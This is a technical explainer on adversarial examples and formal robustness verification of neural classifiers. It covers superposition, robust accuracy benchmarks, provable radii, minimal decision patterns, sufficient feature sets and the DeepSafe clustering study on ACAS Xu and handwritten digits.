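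Real images probably don't meet the sphere result's assumptions. Handwritten digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others, whereas points on a sphere vary equally in all directions. Gilmer and colleagues used one of the high-variation directions to build a set that contained 1% of the digits and was an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow errors about five times further away than the network's. Adversarial training also moves errors further away without making them rarer, which the sphere bound would not allow for a network already at the limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, concludes that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

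### Features that share neurons

Another explanation is superposition, which means that a network's features overlap. Here a feature is a direction in the space of neuron values that stands for some property of the input. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers. At most 512 directions in that space can be at right angles to each other, so some of the 1,000 directions overlap, and raising one feature slightly raises or lowers others.

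Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the overlaps do little harm, but an attacker can activate many. If 100 unrelated features each have an overlap of 0.1 with a target feature, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the target's reading by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The linear explanation involves the same kind of sum, but this one also gives a reason for the unwanted weights, which is that the network has more features than dimensions to represent them.

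Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden neurons and then recover them. When features appeared less often in the data, the networks stored more of them and generally became easier to attack. Conversely, adversarial training made the networks store fewer features.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image classifier is less direct, because they had no way to change its superposition. They compared versions of ResNet-18 that had different amounts of adversarial training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild neuron values from a small number of features. It rebuilt the values more accurately for the more robust versions, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. Something else could make those values easier to rebuild, although they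 could not think of another cause.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using a task whose true labels come from a formula. Each input counts as evidence for one class, and the true label is the class with the most evidence. When the network had fewer hidden dimensions than classes, PGD found adversarial examples whose directions closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the network had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced none, because any change that altered the network's label also altered the true one.

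Adversarial examples for one network often fool another, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to shared features. In the formula task, the arrangement of the features also mattered. When patterns in the data forced separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks carried over, compared with 5% when the arrangement was free to vary.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a more realistic kind of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. On CIFAR-10, with only two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps correlated strongly (0.89) with how an attack changed the scores of classes it wasn't aimed at. With ten dimensions the correlation dropped to 0.16, yet some attacks still succeeded. Those attacks must have relied mostly on something else, perhaps overlaps in earlier layers. Even a high correlation shows only that attacks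 follow the overlaps, not that the overlaps make a network easier to attack. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't the only possible cause.

In the formula task with one dimension per class, a robustness region could extend to where the true label changes. With a fixed number of hidden dimensions, robust accuracy fell as the number of classes rose. If the same holds for ordinary classifiers, they must either have more dimensions or represent fewer features to have wide robustness regions.

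### How robust the best classifiers are

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and that an attack fails to change within a given radius. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with AutoAttack. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give figures for four strong, adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. The radius is 4/255 in L-infinity distance, and the test uses 1,000 images:

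| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Even for Swin-L, the best of the four, changes of at most four brightness steps out of 255 switch the predicted label from right to wrong on more than a sixth of all images. Its robust accuracy is also an upper limit on what a verifier could prove, because at most 62.3% of these images can have a region of that radius in which every input gets the image's true label. The real share may be lower, since attacks can miss counterexamples.

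At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, Crawford and colleagues' ordinary network had a robust accuracy of 0.7% under PGD, and their adversarially trained one had 61.6%. At 16/255 the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 14.2%, so the protection did not extend much further. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust classifiers on the leaderboard for this test, all published between 2018 and 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts a very large network by Bartoldson in first place.

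### The same images in front of people

Reznik and colleagues also asked whether robust classifiers sort images the way people do. They searched with an image generator trained on ImageNet and made 1,008 pictures that two of their four classifiers confidently labeled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time, between 48.6% and 51.3%. The average had to be 50%, because the two classifiers being compared always gave opposite answers, so each person agreed with exactly one of them. The narrow range does show that none of the four was much closer to people than the others. The pictures were not simply ambiguous, since the majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

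The fairer comparison is with 17 other classifiers from near the top of RobustBench, because they had no part in making the pictures. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between these classifiers' robust accuracy and their agreement with people.

The disagreements do not contradict the classifiers' robust accuracy, because the pictures were not small alterations of photographs. Adversarial training at 4/255 directly affects labels only within that distance of a training image, and these pictures could be farther away.

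## How far can a region be widened before it contains a counterexample?

Proving that a box around an input is robust does not show whether a larger box around that input is also robust. Enlarging the box only adds inputs, so once it contains a counterexample, every larger box contains that counterexample too. Each input therefore has a largest provable radius, equal to its distance from the nearest counterexample. Decision patterns and sets of input features have similar limits, but they can usually grow in several ways, and one may rule out another.

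### The largest provable radius

Take the input (1, 0) in the toy network with two inputs, which gets label 1. In a box of radius r around it, x1 is at least 1 − r and x2 is at most r. For r below 0.5, N11 and N12 are on throughout the box, so the sum for N21 is

0.5·(x1 − x2) − 0.2·(x1 + x2) = 0.3·x1 − 0.7·x2.

Label 1 wins wherever this sum is positive. In a box of radius r, the sum is smallest at the corner (1 − r, r), where it equals 0.3 − r. Label 1 therefore wins everywhere in the box if r is below 0.3. At r = 0.3, the corner is (0.7, 0.3), where both scores are 0 and label 1 no longer wins.

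Label 2 wins only if N22 is on. The sum for N22 is 0.6·x2 − 0.4·x1. It is largest at the same corner, where it equals r − 0.4. It reaches zero at (0.6, 0.4), and every box with a radius above 0.4 contains inputs with label 2. So the largest provable radius is 0.3 if a tie counts as a counterexample and 0.4 if it doesn't.

No input with label 2 lies at a distance of exactly 0.4, because (0.6, 0.4) is a tie. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, allow for such cases by defining the radius as an infimum, the largest number that does not exceed the distance of any counterexample, whether or not a counterexample lies at that distance.

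For a larger network, a program can find the radius by bisection. It picks a radius and runs a verifier on the box. A proof means that the largest provable radius is at least that big, and a counterexample means that it is no bigger. For (1, 0), with ties counted as counterexamples and a starting range of 0 to 1, the search begins like this:

| Radius tested | Result | Range left for the largest provable radius |
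|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | counterexample | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | proof | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | counterexample | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | counterexample | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 0.28125 | proof | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |

Ten queries narrow the range to less than 0.001. The search can go faster if it uses the counterexample's distance as the new upper limit. If the verifier refutes the first box with (0.65, 0.35), the upper limit drops to 0.35.

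The ACAS Xu tests by Katz and colleagues give the same kind of range for their first input, 0.025 to 0.05. They found no counterexample for the fifth input, so it has only a lower limit of 0.1.

### Exact distances on small networks

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used bisection to check how close an attack comes to the true minimum. They trained a digit classifier with three layers of 24 neurons, and a second copy with adversarial training. For each network and distance measure, they ran 90 searches, trying to turn each of ten test images into each of the nine other digits.

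Each search started with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. Reluplex then bisected between zero and the distance of the attack's result until the range was below 0.001. Many searches ran out of time. The averages below cover only those that finished:

| Network and distance | Searches finished | Distance found by the attack | Minimal distance |
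|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 |
| adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

(The L1 searches took longer partly because Reluplex needs an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels to compute an absolute value.)

For L-infinity, the attack's result was on average within 12% of the minimum. In individual cases, though, the nearest adversarial example was often 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found, and for a picture of a 9 on the adversarially trained network it was 21% to 47% closer, depending on the target label. In the worst cases, the attack first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and ended at a more distant one. A small first step in the right direction fixed this, but an attacker doesn't know that direction in advance,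 and random first steps did not help much.

Exact distances also make it possible to judge a defence without worrying about future attacks, because no attack can find a counterexample that is closer by more than the 0.001 tolerance. In the 35 searches that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimal distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2.

The factor probably overstates the benefit for these images as a whole, because searches on the ordinary network finished more often when the adversarial example was close. In the 52 that timed out, the closest adversarial example found was at an average distance of about 0.078, twice the average for those that finished. Over all 90 searches, the average was 0.061 on the ordinary network and 0.203 on the adversarially trained one, a factor of 3.3. Where a search timed out, its result is only an upper limit on the distance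 to the closest adversarial example.

An image's largest provable radius is the smallest of the nine distances, one for each wrong label, and not any of these averages. A timeout on a single label can therefore leave the radius undetermined.

### Minimising the distance directly

Mixed-integer programming can find the minimum without bisection. It extends linear programming with variables that must be whole numbers. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses it to build test questions with known answers. Each ReLU gets a variable a that is 0 or 1. If its sum s always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output z has to satisfy

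z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ s − l·(1 − a).

The second and fourth conditions force z to equal s when a = 1, and the first and third force z to equal 0 when a = 0, so the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. For each label other than the expected one, the solver searches for the smallest distance at which that label scores at least as high as the expected one. The smallest of these distances is the largest provable radius.

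*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) sets up the same kind of problem for L1, L2 and L-infinity distance without needing extra integer variables for any of them, which avoids the difficulty Carlini and colleagues had with L1.

Exact distances can also measure the effect of a change in the network. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) reports the minimal L-infinity distance to a randomly chosen wrong label for each of 100 clothing pictures, on networks with two layers of 40 neurons. Cutting the input from 784 pixels to 50 raised the average distance by almost 90% and reduced accuracy by less than 10%. This fits the explanation that adversarial examples result from small changes adding up, because an attacker with 50 pixels has fewer changes to add.

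Elsaleh and colleagues returned to bisection and made it cheaper. Most verifiers start each query from nothing, even when the only difference from the last one is the radius. But if a verifier has shown that a decision pattern contains no counterexample within some box, the same is true within every smaller box. Elsaleh and colleagues store these patterns, which they call conflicts, and use them again in later queries with smaller radii. (A larger box may contain a counterexample that follows the pattern, so the program can't use them in that direction.)

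An experiment on storing conflicts used 1,000 handwritten digits and a network with two layers of 256 neurons. The search again stopped when the range was no wider than 0.001. The Marabou verifier determined the radius for 160 digits without stored conflicts and for 185 with them, and the average time per digit fell from 316 seconds to 234.

### The undecided band

For the other 815 digits, the search ended with a band of radii at which the verifier had neither proved nor refuted that the box was robust. Each band runs from the certified radius, which is the largest radius with a proof, to the distance of the nearest known counterexample.

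The largest radius without a counterexample lies between the certified radius and the distance to the nearest known counterexample. The certified radius may be too small, and *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the two usual reasons: complete verifiers take exponential time, and incomplete ones lose too much precision on deep networks. The distance to the nearest known counterexample may be too large because attacks can miss closer ones.

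*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares the largest radius that linear bounds could certify with the smallest radius at which a PGD attack found a counterexample, for ten handwritten digits. The attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained with linear bounds to be provably robust.

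If PGD came as close to the minimum as the attack that Carlini and colleagues tested, most of a fivefold difference must come from the bounds. This is a guess, because the two studies used different networks and attacks.

Progress since then is hard to express as a single ratio. By the strict test that Elsaleh and colleagues used, the band was still open in 2026 for 81.5% of digits on a network with only 512 hidden neurons. But that test treats even a range from 0.020 to 0.022 as unsettled, which would be good enough for many purposes, and they ran it with Marabou, which is not the fastest verifier. The undecided share is much smaller when one radius is fixed in advance. α,β-CROWN left about 5% of 60,000 questions open in a run described in the 2026 competition report, but the classifiers had been trained to be provably robust. It would probably leave far more open on a large ordinary network.

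Attackers can also use the lower end of the band, the certified radius. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, found that knowing this radius helps an attack find closer adversarial examples, because the attack can skip the region certified to contain none. Their attack produced the closest example 74% more often than comparable attacks, and the median distance was more than 10% smaller. Most of the certificates in their tests came from randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote of a network's labels on many noisy copies of an input and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates confidential. Their attack is also useful for measuring the band, because closer examples lower its upper end.

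### Widening a decision pattern

The nearest counterexample limits a ball's radius in every direction. At (1, 0) in the toy network, the tie at (0.7, 0.3) limits the L-infinity radius to 0.3, even though the network would still predict label 1 however far x2 decreased. A decision pattern can extend far in such directions.

Dropping a condition from a pattern makes it coarser, and a counterexample that follows a pattern also follows every coarser version. Widening therefore ends at a minimal pattern, which would no longer guarantee the label if any condition were dropped. Unlike the largest provable radius, a minimal pattern may not be unique.

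In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues start from a pattern mined from a whole class and look for a minimal one. Their basic method frees one neuron at a time and calls the verifier after each change, much like iterative relaxation. They also use adversarial examples to find, with little computation, which neurons may have to stay fixed.

Suppose a layer has four neurons, and their states on an adversarial example are on, off, on, off. This example is a counterexample to all 16 patterns that fix some subset of these states, from all four to none. Suppose also that the verifier has proved that {1 on, 2 off, 4 on} guarantees the label. The adversarial example fails only the condition on neuron 4. Removing that condition would widen the region to include the example, so it has to stay.

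With a different proved pattern, {1 on, 2 on, 4 on}, the example breaks the conditions on neurons 2 and 4. Freeing both would let it in, so at least one must stay. The adversarial example alone can't settle which one:

- {1 on, 2 on} may be enough to guarantee the label, so that neuron 4 can go.
- {1 on, 4 on} may be enough, so that neuron 2 can go.
- Neither may be enough, because of some other counterexample, so that both have to stay.

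Geng and colleagues' method collects every neuron on which the class pattern differs from at least one adversarial example, and calls the verifier only to check the resulting pattern.

The collected neurons are described as an upper bound on those that matter, but a limited number of adversarial examples can leave some out. On a breast cancer dataset, the collection for one of the two labels had 43 neurons but missed 6 of the 31 in the minimal pattern found by the basic method.

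A third method frees random groups of neurons at once, and keeps a change if the verifier can still prove the pattern. For a network with four layers of 256 neurons, the results for the digit 0 were:

| Method | Neurons listed | Calls to the verifier | Test images of 0 that follow the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| class pattern, before any widening | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| freeing one neuron at a time | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
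| freeing random groups | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| using adversarial examples | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

The basic method frees about a third of the neurons, and the resulting region contains nearly all the zeros. Using random groups achieves most of that gain with less than a twentieth of the verifier calls. Some of the 480 fixed neurons may be unnecessary, because each call was limited to five minutes and a neuron stayed fixed if the call timed out.

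Two details make the results less impressive than they look. Geng and colleagues also count a pattern as proved when the proof covers only the inputs that both follow the pattern and lie in a box around a reference input. They also estimate that the region for 0 grew by a factor of 10^8 in volume, but with 784 pixels, widening each pixel's range by just 2.4% has the same effect, since 1.024^784 is about 10^8.

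### Coverage of one advisory

Geng and colleagues also compared boxes and patterns on an ACAS Xu network. They looked at head-on encounters and at the region where the advisory is "weak left", and measured how much of it each kind of proved region covers:

| Proved region | Share of the "weak left" region |
|---|---|
| boxes around three inputs | 4.23% |
| a separate pattern for each of the three inputs | 7.64% |
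| one pattern shared by the three inputs | 10.61% |
| one pattern learned from the whole "weak left" region | 26.36% |
| the same pattern after freeing unnecessary neurons | 32.43% |

The boxes do worst because each has to stop at its nearest adversarial example, and some of the three inputs are near the edge of the region. Learning the pattern from more inputs gives the biggest gain, almost 16 percentage points, and freeing neurons adds another 6. Two thirds of the region remains uncovered, perhaps because its shape is too irregular for a single pattern.

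VGG-19, a classifier of photographs, is too big for this kind of proof. Geng and colleagues still used adversarial examples to estimate patterns for five of its classes, based on the 8,192 neurons in its fully connected layers. They then made 100 new adversarial examples for each of several correctly labelled photographs that followed the patterns, and none of the new examples followed them. However, the patterns are strict, covering about 40% of the training photographs in each class, and the attacks tried only to change the label. An attack that also tried to keep the listed neurons in their original states would be a harder test.

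### The same search inside a verifier

Branch and bound works in the opposite direction, adding conditions to a pattern one at a time until it can prove the part that remains. On each path through the resulting tree, the proof first succeeds at some depth. Ren and colleagues call the collection of these depths the verdict boundary. The name can mislead because this boundary separates unproved from proved subproblems, and the network's label may not change anywhere near it.

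Ordinary branch and bound finds the boundary by computing a bound at every depth. Ren and colleagues skip depths by adding several conditions at once. If the proof on a path first succeeds at depth 13, a standard exponential search would try depths 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, then bisect between 8 and 16 by trying 12, 14 and 13. It would compute 8 bounds below the starting point instead of 13. A second version predicts where the bound will turn positive from how fast it has been rising.

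Skipping works only if extra conditions rarely make the bound worse. With α,β-CROWN they sometimes do, because the program searches for good bounds separately in each part. The bound never fell along at least 97% of paths on four of five test networks, and along 72% on the fifth. Over 500 verification problems on digits and small photographs, the method cut the average time by 17% to 30%, depending on the network.

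### Which input features have to stay fixed

A region can also grow by letting some input features vary freely while the others keep their values. A set of features is sufficient for a label if fixing them at their current values guarantees that label, whatever values the other features take. The fewer features a sufficient set contains, the wider the region.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, proved a relation between these sets and counterexamples. Take a classifier with three features, each 0 or 1, that answers "yes" when x1 is 1 and at least one of x2 and x3 is 1. The smallest sets of values that guarantee each answer are:

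| Answer | Values that guarantee it |
|---|---|
| yes | x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 |
| yes | x1 = 1 and x3 = 1 |
| no | x1 = 0 |
| no | x2 = 0 and x3 = 0 |

Every "yes" set conflicts with every "no" set, meaning that they give different values to at least one feature. This has to be true for any classifier. If two such sets had no conflict, some input would satisfy both and would have to get both answers. (Ignatiev and colleagues call the "no" sets counterexamples to "yes", although each one describes many inputs.)

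*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes the 2019 theorem, which is about the whole input space, from a later version about a single input. At (1, 1, 1), where the answer is "yes", the minimal sufficient feature sets are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. The minimal sets whose features can be changed to alter the answer are {x1} and {x2, x3}. Each sufficient set shares a feature with each set that can alter the answer.

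Every sufficient set contains at least one feature from each set of features that can alter the label. If it contained none, changing those features would leave every value in the sufficient set the same, so the label could not change. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every set that can alter the label is sufficient. If it were not, some input would match the original on the whole set but get a different label. The features on which the two inputs differ could then alter the label, but none of them would be in the set, which contradicts the assumption.

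A verifier can use this to build a sufficient set from counterexamples. For (1, 1, 1), the search might go as follows:

1. Fix nothing. The verifier finds (0, 0, 0). Restoring x2 and x3 leaves the answer at "no", so changing x1 is enough. At least x1 must be fixed.
2. Fix x1. The verifier finds (1, 0, 0). Restoring either x2 or x3 brings back "yes", so the change needs both. At least one of them must be fixed.
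3. Fix x1 and x2. The verifier proves that the answer is always "yes".

At each step, the program picks the smallest set of features that shares a feature with every counterexample so far. Finding that set is NP-hard in general, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) says this approach is often more efficient than searching for the smallest sufficient set directly.

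Ignatiev and colleagues tested networks that distinguish 5s from 6s in images where every pixel is either black or white. For one image of a 5, they let only a patch of 20 pixels vary. Keeping any one of those pixels black was sufficient for the network to classify the image as a 5, whatever the colors of the other 19, so changing the label to 6 required turning all 20 white. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) gives an example of the opposite case, in which changing any one of three features can alter the label, so all three must be fixed to guarantee it.

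### Free features within a limited distance

*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) shows that the same relation holds when no feature may change by more than a chosen distance. This connects sufficient sets to the largest provable radius. At (1, 0) in the toy network, with ties counted as counterexamples:

| Largest change allowed | Smallest sets that can alter label 1 | Smallest sufficient sets |
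|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | the empty set |
| 0.35 | {x1, x2} | {x1} and {x2} |
| 0.5 | {x2} | {x2} |

Below the largest provable radius of 0.3, both inputs can vary without producing a counterexample. At 0.35, an attacker has to change both inputs to produce one, so fixing either input prevents it. At 0.5, changing x2 alone can produce a counterexample, so x2 has to stay fixed and only x1 can vary.

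The usual procedure goes through the features one at a time and checks whether the label stays the same when that feature and all those already freed can vary. It frees the feature if the verifier proves this, and keeps it fixed if the verifier finds a counterexample or times out. The features still fixed at the end are sufficient to guarantee the label, but on real networks many of them may be fixed only because the verifier ran out of time.

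De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, put the timeouts in a separate group. Features in this "unknown" group continue to vary in later queries. Their worked example has nine features and lets each one change by up to 0.6:

| Procedure | Freed | Fixed after a counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| usual | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 | 6 | 7, 9 |
| with a separate group | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6, 8, 9 | 7 |

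Letting feature 7 vary made counterexamples easier to find, and the verifier found them for features 8 and 9. The resulting set has four features instead of three, but each one except feature 7 now has a counterexample.

De Palma and colleagues also made the procedure faster. Their program tests features in groups when proofs seem likely, reuses the splits from earlier queries, and runs a quick attack before the full verifier. They report counterexamples on networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, whereas earlier methods performed poorly on networks with more than a few dozen.

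One example is a handwritten digit classified by a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, where each pixel can change by up to 0.25. The usual procedure leaves a large part of the picture fixed, which explains very little. Once the timeouts are separated out, the pixels that have counterexamples form a small group that points to a recognisable change in the digit.

### Moving the centre

A box around a known input may be small only because the input is near the edge of its label's region. In the toy network, moving the centre from (1, 0) to (1, −1) raises the largest provable radius from 0.3 to 1. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) moves the centre systematically. Its first method finds the counterexample nearest the current centre, then looks for others in chosen directions, including opposite the first and at right angles to it. It averages these points to get a new centre and repeats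 until the radius stops changing. The final ball touches the edge of the region in at least two places. A second method collects many balls to cover more of the region.

Chehade and colleagues find the nearest counterexample with mixed-integer programming, which gives the exact radius. A faster version, up to six times as fast, first solves a problem without integer variables, then adds them only for the few neurons whose sums are zero in that solution. In their tests, its radii were within 0.004 of the exact ones. However, the faster version could return a counterexample that is not the nearest, which would make the ball slightly too big. A proof can rely on this version only if a complete verifier checks the final ball or the solver's conditions for an exact answer are met.

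### Cutting around a counterexample

When a box contains a counterexample, most of it may still be robust. For example, the box of radius 0.4 around (1, 0) fails if ties count as counterexamples. Halving it along each input gives four quarters, and label 1 wins everywhere in three of them. Those three have a total area of 0.48, compared with 0.36 for the largest single box around (1, 0) that a verifier can prove robust.

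VERAPAK, a verifier described by Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, keeps a queue of undecided boxes. If a box contains a known counterexample, VERAPAK splits the box, sends the piece with the counterexample to the verification step, and returns the other pieces to the queue. It also splits any box that the verification step can't decide, and runs quick attacks on the pieces.

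Boxes fit a slanted decision boundary badly. Cutting the remaining quarter of the toy box into four again produces two pieces where label 1 wins and two that contain both label 1 and ties. More cuts shrink the mixed pieces but never get rid of them, so a program that splits every undecided box could run forever. Davis and colleagues wrote a formal model of VERAPAK's splitting step and used the proof tool Dafny to show that the process always ends and that the pieces cover the original box without gaps, even if the verification step returns "unknown" every time. Some boxes may still be undecided when the process ends.

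The other difficulty is the number of pieces. Cutting a two-dimensional box into four along each side gives 16 pieces, but cutting every pixel range of a digit image in half would give 2^784. VERAPAK therefore splits only some of the input ranges at a time, usually starting with the widest.

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) shows that finding every part of a box where a property holds is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a 3-SAT formula. Its program instead uses a statistical test, which draws n random inputs from a piece of the box and accepts the piece if the property holds for all of them. With confidence 1 − R^n, the property then holds for at least a share R of the piece. About 4,600 inputs give 99% confidence that it holds for at least 99.9%. The remaining 0.1%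 may consist entirely of counterexamples, so an accepted piece is not a robustness region.

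## When is a counterexample a real error, and when is a proven region correct?

A verifier compares a network's labels with the label in a property that the user wrote. It has no access to true labels, so it cannot determine whether all the inputs in a region should share a label, or whether the label it has proved for them is correct.

Suppose a network takes a temperature in degrees Celsius and should label it "ice" below 0 and "water" from 0 upward. Its training was imperfect, so it switches labels at 3 instead.

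| Region | Network's label | True label | Verifier's answer | What the answer means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | always water | always water | proof of "water" | the network is right throughout |
| 1 to 5 | changes at 3 | always water | counterexample to "water", such as 2 | a real error |
| −5 to 2 | always ice | changes at 0 | proof of "ice" | the proof is valid, but the network is wrong from 0 to 2 |
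| −10 to 10 | changes at 3 | changes at 0 | counterexample to "ice", such as 7 | the network is right about 7, and the property asked for too much |

In the last row, the errors between 0 and 3 all satisfy the property, so the verifier cannot return them as counterexamples. It can return only correctly labelled inputs. In a variant of the first row, the network labels every input from 1 to 2 "ice", but the true label is "water" throughout. The verifier proves this region robust because the network's label is constant, even though every label in it is wrong.

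A counterexample is an error if its true label is the one the property requires. If its true label is different, the network may have labelled it correctly or given it a third label that is also wrong.

### Regions that should have one label

The user of a real network has no formula for the true label, only a set of labelled inputs. *DeepSafe* uses these inputs to look for regions where the true label is probably constant. It starts with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the clusters stop changing.

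Ordinary k-means ignores labels. The modified version first runs k-means with k equal to the number of labels. If a cluster contains inputs with different labels, the program runs k-means again on that cluster alone, with k equal to the number of labels in it, and repeats this until every cluster has a single label. In an illustration with stars and circles, the first pass gives two mixed clusters, and the splitting ends with three clusters of stars and two of circles.

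The method then sets each cluster's radius to the average distance of its members from the centre. A ball that reached the furthest member would extend into sparsely populated space, where another label might begin. For example, a cluster of five known inputs at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 on a line has its centre at 4. The furthest member is 6 away, but the average distance is 2.4, so the candidate region runs from 1.6 to 6.4 and leaves out the known inputs at 1 and 10.

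The method assumes that the true label of every input within this radius is the cluster's label. If the assumption holds, any input in the region that the model labels differently is a real error. The method's developers trust this assumption only for dense clusters, where density is the number of members divided by the average distance.

The hypothesis is plausible close to known inputs, but the procedure does not test it. The clustering uses every input whose label is known, including the test set, so no labelled inputs are left to check whether unseen inputs in a region have the expected label. Unseen inputs of another class could lie between the known inputs without affecting the clusters. One partial check is whether regions with different labels overlap, since the hypothesis must then be false for at least one of them.

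### One check for each wrong label

To test a region with centre c, radius r and label l, the verifier runs a separate search for each wrong label l'. It looks for an input x such that

distance(x, c) ≤ r and score of l' ≥ score of l.

If no such input exists, the network never gives the label l' to an input in the region, a guarantee called targeted robustness. For a network that reads traffic lights, a proof that it never labels a green light red would be valuable even if it sometimes labels one yellow. If the searches find no such input for any wrong label, the region is fully safe.

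The program starts with the wrong label that has the highest score at the centre. That label is the most likely to produce a counterexample, and Reluplex usually finds counterexamples faster than proofs. The network does not always assign the label l' to a counterexample found in the search for l', since a third label may score higher.

The ACAS Xu clusters use L2 distance, which Reluplex cannot handle, so the verifier searches the L1 ball with the same centre and radius. The L1 distance is never smaller than the L2 distance, so the L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball, and every counterexample found there is in the cluster's region. The preprint of *DeepSafe* justifies the search by stating this inequality the wrong way round, but the error does not affect the conclusion.

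A proof covers much less than the region. With five inputs, the L1 ball has about 5% of the volume of the L2 ball of the same radius.

### Counterexamples that experts rejected

The developers clustered about 2.7 million labelled inputs to one ACAS Xu network, which gave 7,100 clusters with more than one member. They checked the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours for each:

| Result | Clusters |
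|---|---|
| proof against every wrong label | 18 |
| proof against some wrong labels, timeout on the rest | 9 |
| timeout on every wrong label | 3 |
| at least one counterexample | 6 |

The rows add up to 36, and the preprint does not account for the other four clusters. The abstract of the 2018 conference version of *DeepSafe* does not resolve the discrepancy, because it mentions only "many regions which were safe". It also describes the inputs in these regions as "guaranteed to be classified correctly", but a verifier can guarantee only that the network gives each input the cluster's label. Whether that label is correct depends on the hypothesis, although experts on the system did confirm the 18 safe regions.

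The engineers who built the networks did not accept every counterexample as an error. They wanted a counterexample to have the same relative heading and the same two aircraft speeds as nearby inputs that the network labelled correctly. Only the distance and angle to the other aircraft could differ.

The developers therefore searched two flat slices of each of the six regions. One slice fixed the heading and speeds at the cluster centre's values, and the other fixed them at the cluster's most common combination. In a ball of radius r, a slice at distance d from the centre has to shrink to a radius of √(r² − d²) to stay inside the ball. For example, a slice 3 away from the centre of a ball of radius 5 has a radius of 4.

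In two of the six clusters, the slices contained no counterexamples. In the other four, the verifier found new ones that met the engineers' condition, including a case where the network advised "strong left" instead of "strong right". The experts accepted these as valid errors but described them as borderline and not interesting or crucial.

Each slice covers only one combination of heading and speeds, and a cluster may contain many other realistic ones, so ruling out two slices does not clear the first two clusters entirely.

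On handwritten digits, 88 of 90 searches found a counterexample. The clustering divided 60,000 images into 4,524 clusters with more than one member and 3,029 with just one, and the developers checked the ten densest clusters against all nine wrong digits. The two searches that found none were for the least likely digit in each of the two densest clusters. The developers converted the counterexamples to images and judged them valid. Some were recognisable 1s that the network took for an 8, a 4 or a 3.

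These results are more informative about the network than about the method for choosing regions. A network that fails in nearly every dense cluster has real errors close to typical digits, even if the hypothesis is wrong about some of the images.

### Why labels have to change somewhere

Separate regions are necessary because no useful classifier can meet the simpler requirement, often called global robustness, that covers the whole input space. Under that requirement, any two inputs less than a distance e apart must get the same label.

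The label must change somewhere on the line between any two inputs with different labels. Two close inputs on either side of that change break the requirement, however small e is, so only a network that gives every input the same label can satisfy it.

In the temperature example, −0.001 is ice and 0.001 is water, so a network is right to label them differently. *DeepSafe* avoids treating such differences as errors by requiring a constant label only inside dense clusters, away from places where the true label is likely to change.

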